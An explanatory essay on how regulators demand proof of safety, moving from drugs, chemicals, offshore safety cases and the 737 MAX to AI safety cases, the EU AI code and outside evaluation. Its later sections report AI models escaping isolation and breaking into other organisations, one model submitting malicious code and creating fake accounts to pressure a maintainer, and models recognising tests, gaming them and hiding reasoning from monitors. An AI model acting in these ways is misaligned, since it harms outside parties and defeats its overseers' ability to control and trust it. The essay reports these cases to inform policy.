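In 1937 a new liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans. The manufacturer had not tested its solvent for toxicity, and no law required it to. The next year Congress made companies send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected, so a slow reviewer could allow a dangerous drug onto the market.

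In September 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide. She repeatedly found the evidence incomplete, which stopped the application from taking effect automatically. By the time the company withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress then abolished automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

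An American drug company now goes through these steps:

1. It tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then sends the FDA the results and a protocol for the first human trial. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trial.
2. In phase 1, it gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to study safety and dose.
3. In phase 2, it looks for benefits and side effects in up to several hundred patients.
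4. In phase 3, it usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. It can agree the design with the FDA in advance.
5. It applies for approval. FDA staff examine data on individual patients, rerun analyses and inspect trial sites.
6. After approval, it reports side effects, and the FDA can order further studies.

Untried measures are often kept out of safety codes because there is no proof that they work, and no one can get that proof without trying them. Staged trials offer a way around this problem. A drug company, for example, tests its product on a few people first, and has to justify each larger trial with the results of the last.

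The FDA also sees trial results that companies leave unpublished. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the other 36, journals had published three as negative and 11 in a form that made the results look positive, and 22 never appeared. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded.

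Even so, the company chooses which drug to develop and usually designs the trials, so some of the bias in sponsored studies remains. Trials also miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case.

### Chemicals: no data, no market

Until 2007, EU law required companies to test new chemicals but let them keep selling about 100,000 older ones unless the authorities found a problem. These older chemicals made up nearly all the tonnage on the market. The REACH regulation ended this division with a rule known as "no data, no market". As BfR explains, companies can market a substance only after registering it and supplying the required safety information. The rule generally applies from one tonne a year per company, and larger quantities require more tests.

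By the last main deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances, but many of the files had gaps. BfR and Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, checked whether files on substances made or imported in large quantities met the legal requirements for information on particular hazards. The table combines their results, published in *REACH Compliance* (2020), with results from checks by the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), reported in Citeline's *ECHA Report* and Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*.

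| Check | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| German study, over 1,000 tonnes a year | 1,814 files | On average, a third met the requirements for each hazard, a third lacked important data and a third were unclear |
| German study, 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year | 2,053 files | On average, 45% of entries met the requirements, 24% did not and 31% were unclear |
| ECHA, 2016 | 183 checks | 168 requests for more information (92%) |
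| ECHA, 2018 | 286 evaluations | 211 requests for more information (74%) |

ECHA's percentages probably exaggerate the problem, because the agency tends to pick files that look weak. The German figures are a better guide to ordinary files, but they are uncertain too. REACH encourages companies to avoid unnecessary animal tests by using existing data or justifying why they left a test out, and the researchers often could not tell whether a justification was good enough.

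The main weakness of REACH is that a company can sell a substance while its file is deficient. ECHA first checks that the file is complete, but this does little to test the quality of the studies. If ECHA finds a gap in a later check, it usually sets a deadline for filling it, and sales continue. BfR notes that the law originally required ECHA to carry out this later check on only 5 per cent of files.

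Suppose a company skips a test that costs €100,000. If it has a 5 per cent chance of being checked, and the only consequence is having to run the test later, its expected cost is €5,000. Raising the chance to 20 per cent raises the expected cost to €20,000, so the company still saves money by waiting. If it would also lose €1 million in sales, the expected cost is €55,000 at a 5 per cent chance and €220,000 at 20 per cent. Running the test at the start is cheaper only in the last case.

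In 2020 the European Commission raised the minimum share to be checked from 5 to 20 per cent. ECHA planned to go further and check about 30 per cent of registered substances by 2027, according to Assent. Companies had also re-evaluated 5,833 files since 2019 under a scheme run by the trade association CEFIC, according to *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report* (Warmington, 2025). About 73 per cent of the files they re-evaluated in 2024 had needed or would need new information.

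Companies also have to keep their files up to date. Food Packaging Forum cites a 2019 finding that 55 per cent of companies had no system for this and 18 per cent were breaking the rule. ECHA's latest report on REACH still lists poor data and late updates as problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

Britain copied REACH when it left the EU, but many British firms did not own the data behind their European registrations, so the government gave them extra years to supply it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) acknowledges in *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* that, as a result, most British files submitted by the end of 2025 contained little data. HSE can still influence the design of future studies, because a firm that proposes a test in its file has to wait for HSE's decision,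 and HSE can change, replace or refuse the test.

### Reasonably practicable

HSE also regulates workplaces, where British law makes employers prove that they could not reasonably have done more. The idea owes much to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that propping up all its roadways would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that the Board was liable unless it could show that the money, time and trouble needed to prevent the risk were grossly disproportionate to it. The Board had not shown this, so the miner's widow won.

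The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

For example, if a guard rail would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 50 workers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, it would prevent 0.1 deaths on average over 20 years (50 × 20 × 0.0001). If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000, and a rail that costs £300,000 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the employer must install any such rail that costs up to £600,000, including this one. HSE sets no fixed multiple, but expects it to be higher for more serious risks.

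Inspectors usually ask whether the employer follows good practice before considering any such calculation. HSE uses this term for standards that it accepts as satisfying the law in a particular situation. These can come from official codes, technical standards or industry guidance, but a practice does not qualify just because it is common. An employer that falls short has to meet the standard or show that its own method is at least as safe. Following good practice may not be enough if the site is unusual or a better method has become practicable.

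Current practice is therefore a starting point in this system, much as it is under the EU's rules on best available techniques. But it provides no safe harbour, so a factory that follows good practice can still be asked what else it could have done.

### The safety case

Firms in the most dangerous industries have to write a safety case before they operate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, found that government inspections had been too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

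The operator of an offshore platform now identifies the ways a major accident could happen, such as a gas leak that ignites. It estimates how likely each is and how many people it could kill. It then describes the valves, alarms, fire walls and procedures that reduce the risk, and explains why doing more would not be reasonably practicable. The operator also has to have independent specialists examine the safety-critical equipment. It cannot start work until the regulator accepts this safety case, which it has to review at least every five years. Inspectors can visit to check whether the crew works as the safety case describes.

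Requiring the firm to prove safety lets a regulator deal with hazards that no code mentions. But the regulator needs inspectors who understand the technology well enough to notice what the firm has left out.

The British military's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case too. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems, which did most of the work, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. The Ministry of Defence and its outside adviser, QinetiQ, failed to catch the problem.

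Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She thought they should look for ways it could fail. She also found little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. This evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare and regulations usually change along with the technology.

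### Boeing checked Boeing

American law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it, and the manufacturer supplies the tests and analyses. The FAA can authorise some of the manufacturer's employees to check this work on its behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that doing all the checking itself would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion.

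Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but some of the FAA staff who needed to know did not learn of the change.

A congressional investigation in 2020 found that Boeing had relied on pilots reacting to a fault within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The investigators found no sign that Boeing had given this result to the FAA, although some Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew about it. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

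Boeing formally had to prove that the aircraft was safe, but its own staff did much of the checking, and the FAA could not question a simulator result it had not seen. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf. The FAA still delegates checks because it lacks the staff to do them all itself.

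### Who pays for proof

A delay can also lead to deaths. If a new drug would save 1,000 people a year and the company needs two more years to prove that it works, 2,000 people die who might have lived. Their families will probably never know that the drug could have helped, whereas the victims of a dangerous drug are easy to identify. A regulator therefore has reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one.

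In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before the law and had fallen in other countries too. After protests by people with AIDS, the FDA formalised a faster route to approval in 1992. It can approve a drug for a serious illness on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company agrees to confirm the benefit later. Some companies have taken years to finish the confirming trials, and the drug is on sale without that proof in the meantime, a weakness REACH shares.

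Having to prove safety also favours large firms. A £5 million study costs a firm that earns £10 million half a year's revenue, but costs a firm that earns £1 billion only 0.5%. REACH reduces this disadvantage by requiring less data for smaller quantities and letting companies share studies. But companies that registered a chemical together have little incentive to keep paying for updates.

Older products can also gain an advantage. When the EU required tests only for new chemicals, a company could avoid testing by selling an old one. A rule that made platforms prove the safety of new feeds but exempted existing ones would have the same effect.

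A regulator also could not approve every change to a feed, because platforms update their software too often. It would have to pick out the changes that matter, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for new features.

### Safety cases at AI developers

Some AI developers have begun to adopt safety cases without a regulator's involvement. Google DeepMind promised in 2025 to review a safety case before releasing a model that reached certain danger thresholds. The same year, Anthropic published an argument that its models posed a very low risk of sabotaging human work, and gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a less redacted version to review.

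In July 2026, models built by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped their controls during a security test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

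OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers a model's progress from research to staff use and then to public release. A Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model has to pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. Staff use is riskier in some ways, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's code.

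OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. Inside the company, missing evidence can therefore delay the product, as it does for medicines. OpenAI is sometimes willing to give up a release. It cancelled one in September, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

An offshore operator cannot start operating until a regulator accepts its safety case, but OpenAI can continue training without such acceptance. OpenAI produces the evidence, sets the standard and judges the result itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

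Outsiders can read OpenAI's claims but cannot easily test them. The table lists four, with the kind of evidence that would help.

| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Training runs have no internet access | Network records and a chance to attempt an escape |
| Model output stops within 35 seconds of an order | Surprise stop orders, timed by the outsider |
| OpenAI monitors all research and staff use of its most advanced models | Computing records to compare with the monitoring logs |
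| Reviewers hold back models when the evidence is weak | Past reviews, including any that leaders overruled |

Even a true claim can cover only part of the risk. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. It has since made the stop automatic when the system detects internet access. The 35 seconds a stop takes are counted only from the stop order, so if detection again took 15 minutes, the model would be online for nearly 16 minutes.

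OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will examine parts of its safety work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

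By early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Neither account establishes what Apollo will be able to see. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, but readers will need to know what the assessors found before OpenAI fixed it.

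Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible assessors, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI decides how much access to grant, and could grant less next time. An HSE inspector does not depend on an operator's goodwill in this way.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may have learned to do well on existing tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible than check the company's argument.

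An offshore operator can draw on decades of data about leaks and fires, and a drug company knows before its main trial what result would count as success. AI developers have not agreed on anything comparable. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that every developer show adequate safeguards before passing shared capability thresholds, starting with proof that people can monitor the model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open what the first threshold would be and what evidence would satisfy it.

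## How are codes for advanced AI written when developers hold the evidence?

AI developers have no agreed standard for proving a model safe, and a regulator that wants to write one must get most of the information it needs from the developers. A developer knows what data it used to train a model, how the model did in internal tests, and which safeguards it tried and dropped. It may also have a more capable model that nobody outside the company has seen. The regulator can question a released chatbot, as any customer can, but will learn little about how the developer built it or what staff can do with a version that has fewer safeguards.

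The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

Developers' evidence has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted without waiting for proof of harm, as Ofcom's critics wanted the regulator to do.

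### Drafting the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice describes how.

The AI Office started the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, charities and copyright holders. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025, then the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

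Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had privileged access. Developers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. Article 56 of the AI Act itself lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, while charities, academics and other experts may "support the process".

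The chairs also had a practical reason to meet developers separately, because only developers could tell them how long a safety test takes or what it costs. But the other participants could not check the developers' answers. British officials had the same problem with platforms in 2021.

Developers did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the code, saying it went far beyond the Act, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most developers of the most advanced models did sign, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers have to show this another way. The code therefore gives signatories some of the certainty that Ofcom's safe harbour provides.

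### Matching the draft to company promises

In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues checked how closely the third draft followed what developers already said they did. For each measure in the draft's 16 safety and security commitments, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for relevant passages. These included safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they plan to manage risks, and model cards, which describe a model and its test results.

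For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The remaining measures had less precedent, so the draft went beyond common practice in places, but it mainly asked developers for things that several of them had already promised in some form.

A code like this can still improve safety. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary. A company cannot rewrite the code whenever it likes, as it can its own framework, and the code also applies to developers that had promised less.

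The study cannot show how demanding the draft was in practice. If a company writes "we test for biological risks", that counts as a match for a measure on biological testing, whether the test takes two days, takes two months or is never run. The method also misses any good practice that a company does not disclose. The researchers did not claim to judge legal compliance, and took no position on what the code should require.

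### Floors that can move

Three kinds of clause tie a developer's duties to what other developers do or to its own past practice. The first is the code's requirement for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. The code defines best practice as the methods developers accept as the best available at the time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. The code can therefore require more than any company currently does. For example, if a university published a better test for biological risks, the AI Office could argue that signatories should use it even if none of them had adopted it yet.

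The wording is less strict in practice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that Measure 4.1 lets each signatory define its own risk tiers and its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could use the best test available and still set a lenient pass mark. Developers also employ many of the researchers who, in effect, decide where the forefront is.

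Another clause reduces the developer's work when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer compares the new model with a reference model whose risks it has reason to consider acceptable. If the new model scores no higher on simple tests of dangerous capabilities and has no known differences that would make it riskier, the developer can skip some steps, including evaluation by independent outsiders.

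The clause has a sensible purpose, because repeating a full assessment for every small update would be wasteful. But it limits what the developer has to prove to the standard set by the reference model. If outsiders missed a flaw in the reference model, they may not get the chance to find it in the next one. The exemption also depends on simple tests, which are less useful if a model can recognise them.

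The third kind of clause appears in companies' own policies. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar clause, which also committed the company to pressing the US government to regulate.

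The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, but still inconveniences legitimate users. Relaxing the safeguard can still increase the risk, because someone who fails with one model can try another. Suppose a company blocks 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival blocks 50. The company could block only 55 and still be more protective than the rival. If the two models failed independently, a person who tried both would then get past at least one of them about 73 per cent of the time, up from about 53 per cent before the change.

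OpenAI's other conditions might rule out such a large cut, but OpenAI would decide whether they did. Such a clause lowers the company's minimum standard towards the practice of its least careful competitor. A code can prevent this by setting a minimum that does not depend on what rivals do. The EU code leaves some doubt about whether it sets one, because signatories choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

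### The AI Office starts asking

Until August 2026, the AI Office could only talk to developers informally. It now has three formal powers over them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as designed to escalate.

The Office can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the developer's normal software interface or by other means, including the source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

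The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* notes that the Commission can fine a developer just for refusing an information request.

The European Commission still prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and says the Office may use its formal powers if these are not enough. These dialogues resemble the informal contact that Coglianese and colleagues recommend, except that developers now know the Office can compel them to answer.

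The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. By 1 September it had sent them to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

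The Office had two incidents from that summer to ask about. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies, but said the Office had asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

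The Office has not publicly used its stronger powers against a developer. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned them in September, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take a model away from customers, but it would not stop the developer from testing it or using it in-house, which is where both incidents began.

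The Act may not cover such testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts it out of reach. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Signatories to the code, however, promise to manage risks over a model's whole life, including development. If the lawyers are right, a signatory could choose how far to keep that promise during development, and the Office would have little power to check.

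The Office has sources besides its whistleblower channel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build products on a developer's model. Those companies may notice faults that the developer missed or did not report, but only in models they can use.

### Models that stay inside the company

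Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Kwon and Casper say it can be riskier than public release because staff may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change experimental code and start training new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code.

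When a developer releases a model, customers, rivals, journalists and academics all produce evidence about it. These outsiders produce no such evidence about a model that the developer uses only internally. A regulator may not know that the model exists, in which case it cannot ask for documents about it.

Two American states have tried to address this directly. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The table compares the two laws' reporting rules with the EU's.

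| | EU Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the regulator learns who is covered | Developers notify the Commission of their most advanced models | No registration | Developers register and renew every two years |
| Risk from internal use | General safety framework; a detailed report only when the model goes on the market | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary every three months |
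| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Power to test the model | Yes | No | No |

The quarterly summaries are an advance because they give a state regular information about models that the public cannot use. But they leave out the test data. A developer could accurately report that a model "did not exceed our threshold for cyber risk" without saying that the model came within one point of the threshold, or that the company had raised the threshold the month before. Neither state can independently check such a report, and outsiders cannot check it either because the summaries are confidential.

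Kwon and Casper find three gaps that occur in different forms in the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and a US federal bill. One is that it is unclear which internal uses the rules cover. Both state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper think this probably includes most internal models once the company has connected them to its tools, but no court has ruled on this.

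Another gap arises because developers keep changing their internal models. The EU code requires a new assessment after a material change, and the state laws let developers set their own criteria for which changes to report. Suppose a developer counts a change as material if it raises the model's score on a hacking test by at least 10 per cent, and compares each version only with the one before. Twelve weekly updates of 3 per cent each would raise the score by 43 per cent without triggering a new assessment. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each version with the last one they fully assessed.

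A regulator often still needs information before it can use its power to obtain information. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), but the department would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register lists the companies that are developing advanced models, but not which models they use internally or how capable those models are.

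Incident reports and whistleblowers help fill these gaps, but usually after something has gone wrong. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Seeing normal operations lets inspectors tell when something is unusual, a comparison that a regulator with only incident reports cannot make.

### Testing by outsiders

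Outside testers can add to the evidence that developers hold. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted.

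It then replayed the scenario and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. A code that tested only whether a model recognises harmful conduct would have missed the problem. Newer Claude models attacked less often but were more likely to say that they were in a test, so they may be safer or may behave better when a situation looks like a test.

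In December the institute reported a more general problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. The institute found that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace this kind of monitoring. A measure in a code that relies on visible reasoning could therefore become less effective even if every developer still complies with it.

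The institute relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and private evaluators depend on developers even more. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe how developers largely control what is tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns. Some evaluators have had very little time or limited access to the model. In September 2026 Anthropic, like OpenAI, promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access, but both promises are voluntary.

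American legislators have begun to create a formal role for outside evaluators, which they often call independent verification organisations. The table lists some of the laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues reviewed.

| Law or bill | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved evaluators; companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases |
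| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Requires large developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Lets evaluators apply for state approval, but does not make developers use them |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require the largest developers to have an assessment every six months by a federally licensed evaluator |

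Connecticut's scheme gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it creates some of the risks of a safe harbour. A company that passed a narrow test could present the result in court as evidence that it was careful in general. Kalkar and colleagues propose limiting this risk by tying each finding to a specific version and use of a system.

They also propose that evaluators record their plan before testing begins, and that a neutral body settle disputes over access. If a developer withholds something important, the evaluator should be able to report having too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This last proposal is especially useful because a developer would gain less by refusing access, but it works only if customers, courts or regulators treat such a finding as a bad sign.

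Kalkar and colleagues worry that laws focused on catastrophic risk will produce evaluators who can answer developers' questions but not those of hospitals, employers and the public. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from a wider market. Their concern about independence is still well founded, because there are few qualified evaluators and many share professional and social networks with the developers' staff.

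### Evaluators by law, and the charge of capture

In November 2026, Amodei went beyond the voluntary promises and called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His plan would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

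Capture means an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. A large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, and a company that helps write the test may write one it already passes. Kalkar and colleagues give some support to the concern about company-written tests, describing a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Many serious harms would fall below that threshold.

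The charge is a weaker objection to inspection itself. Amodei's plan would expose Anthropic to outside inspectors it could not dismiss, and the burden on small competitors would be limited if the law applied only to the largest developers, as California's main duties do. How much the companies gained would depend on how independent the evaluators were. If the government chose the evaluators, paid them from a levy on developers and let them publish their findings, developers would have much less control than they have now. If developers chose and paid the evaluators, a legal requirement might mostly give official approval to the present arrangement.

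### How much evidence before a rule?

The wider argument about AI codes is over how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of the risks if they pursue highly committal policies. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

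There are good reasons for this position. Regulators can waste money on the wrong remedy, and may find it hard to withdraw a rule once companies have adapted to it. Evidence can also show where action would be more effective. If someone needs materials from a laboratory supplier to make a biological weapon, stricter checks by suppliers would reduce the danger whether or not the person used AI.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a full account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to study than others, and there is no record of disasters that have not yet happened. If governments demand strong evidence before they require disclosure, they may never obtain that evidence.

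Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer can do, while process rules govern how the developer does it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A lack of evidence may be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. They list 15 such policies, including registration of models, risk assessments by third parties and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the US federal government had each adopted one.

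None of the governments examined had adopted a policy of letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Such a policy would apply the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper* to AI. A developer that skipped a test could not easily call it impractical if two rivals had run it.

Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of process rules when they call the risk of unnecessary paperwork negligible. The European chemicals files show that companies can submit a lot of paperwork while leaving out important data, and a regulator needs staff to notice what is missing. Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Their list partly addresses this by requiring developers to carry out risk assessments as well as report them.

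They also accuse the 2024 article of concealing conflicts of interest, because five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups. Readers needed to know about these ties, though they do not show that the argument is wrong. Several of the same researchers wrote about the subject again in 2025 and listed such ties. By then they also wanted governments to make developers disclose more about their safety practices and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. The two sides now largely agree on process rules.

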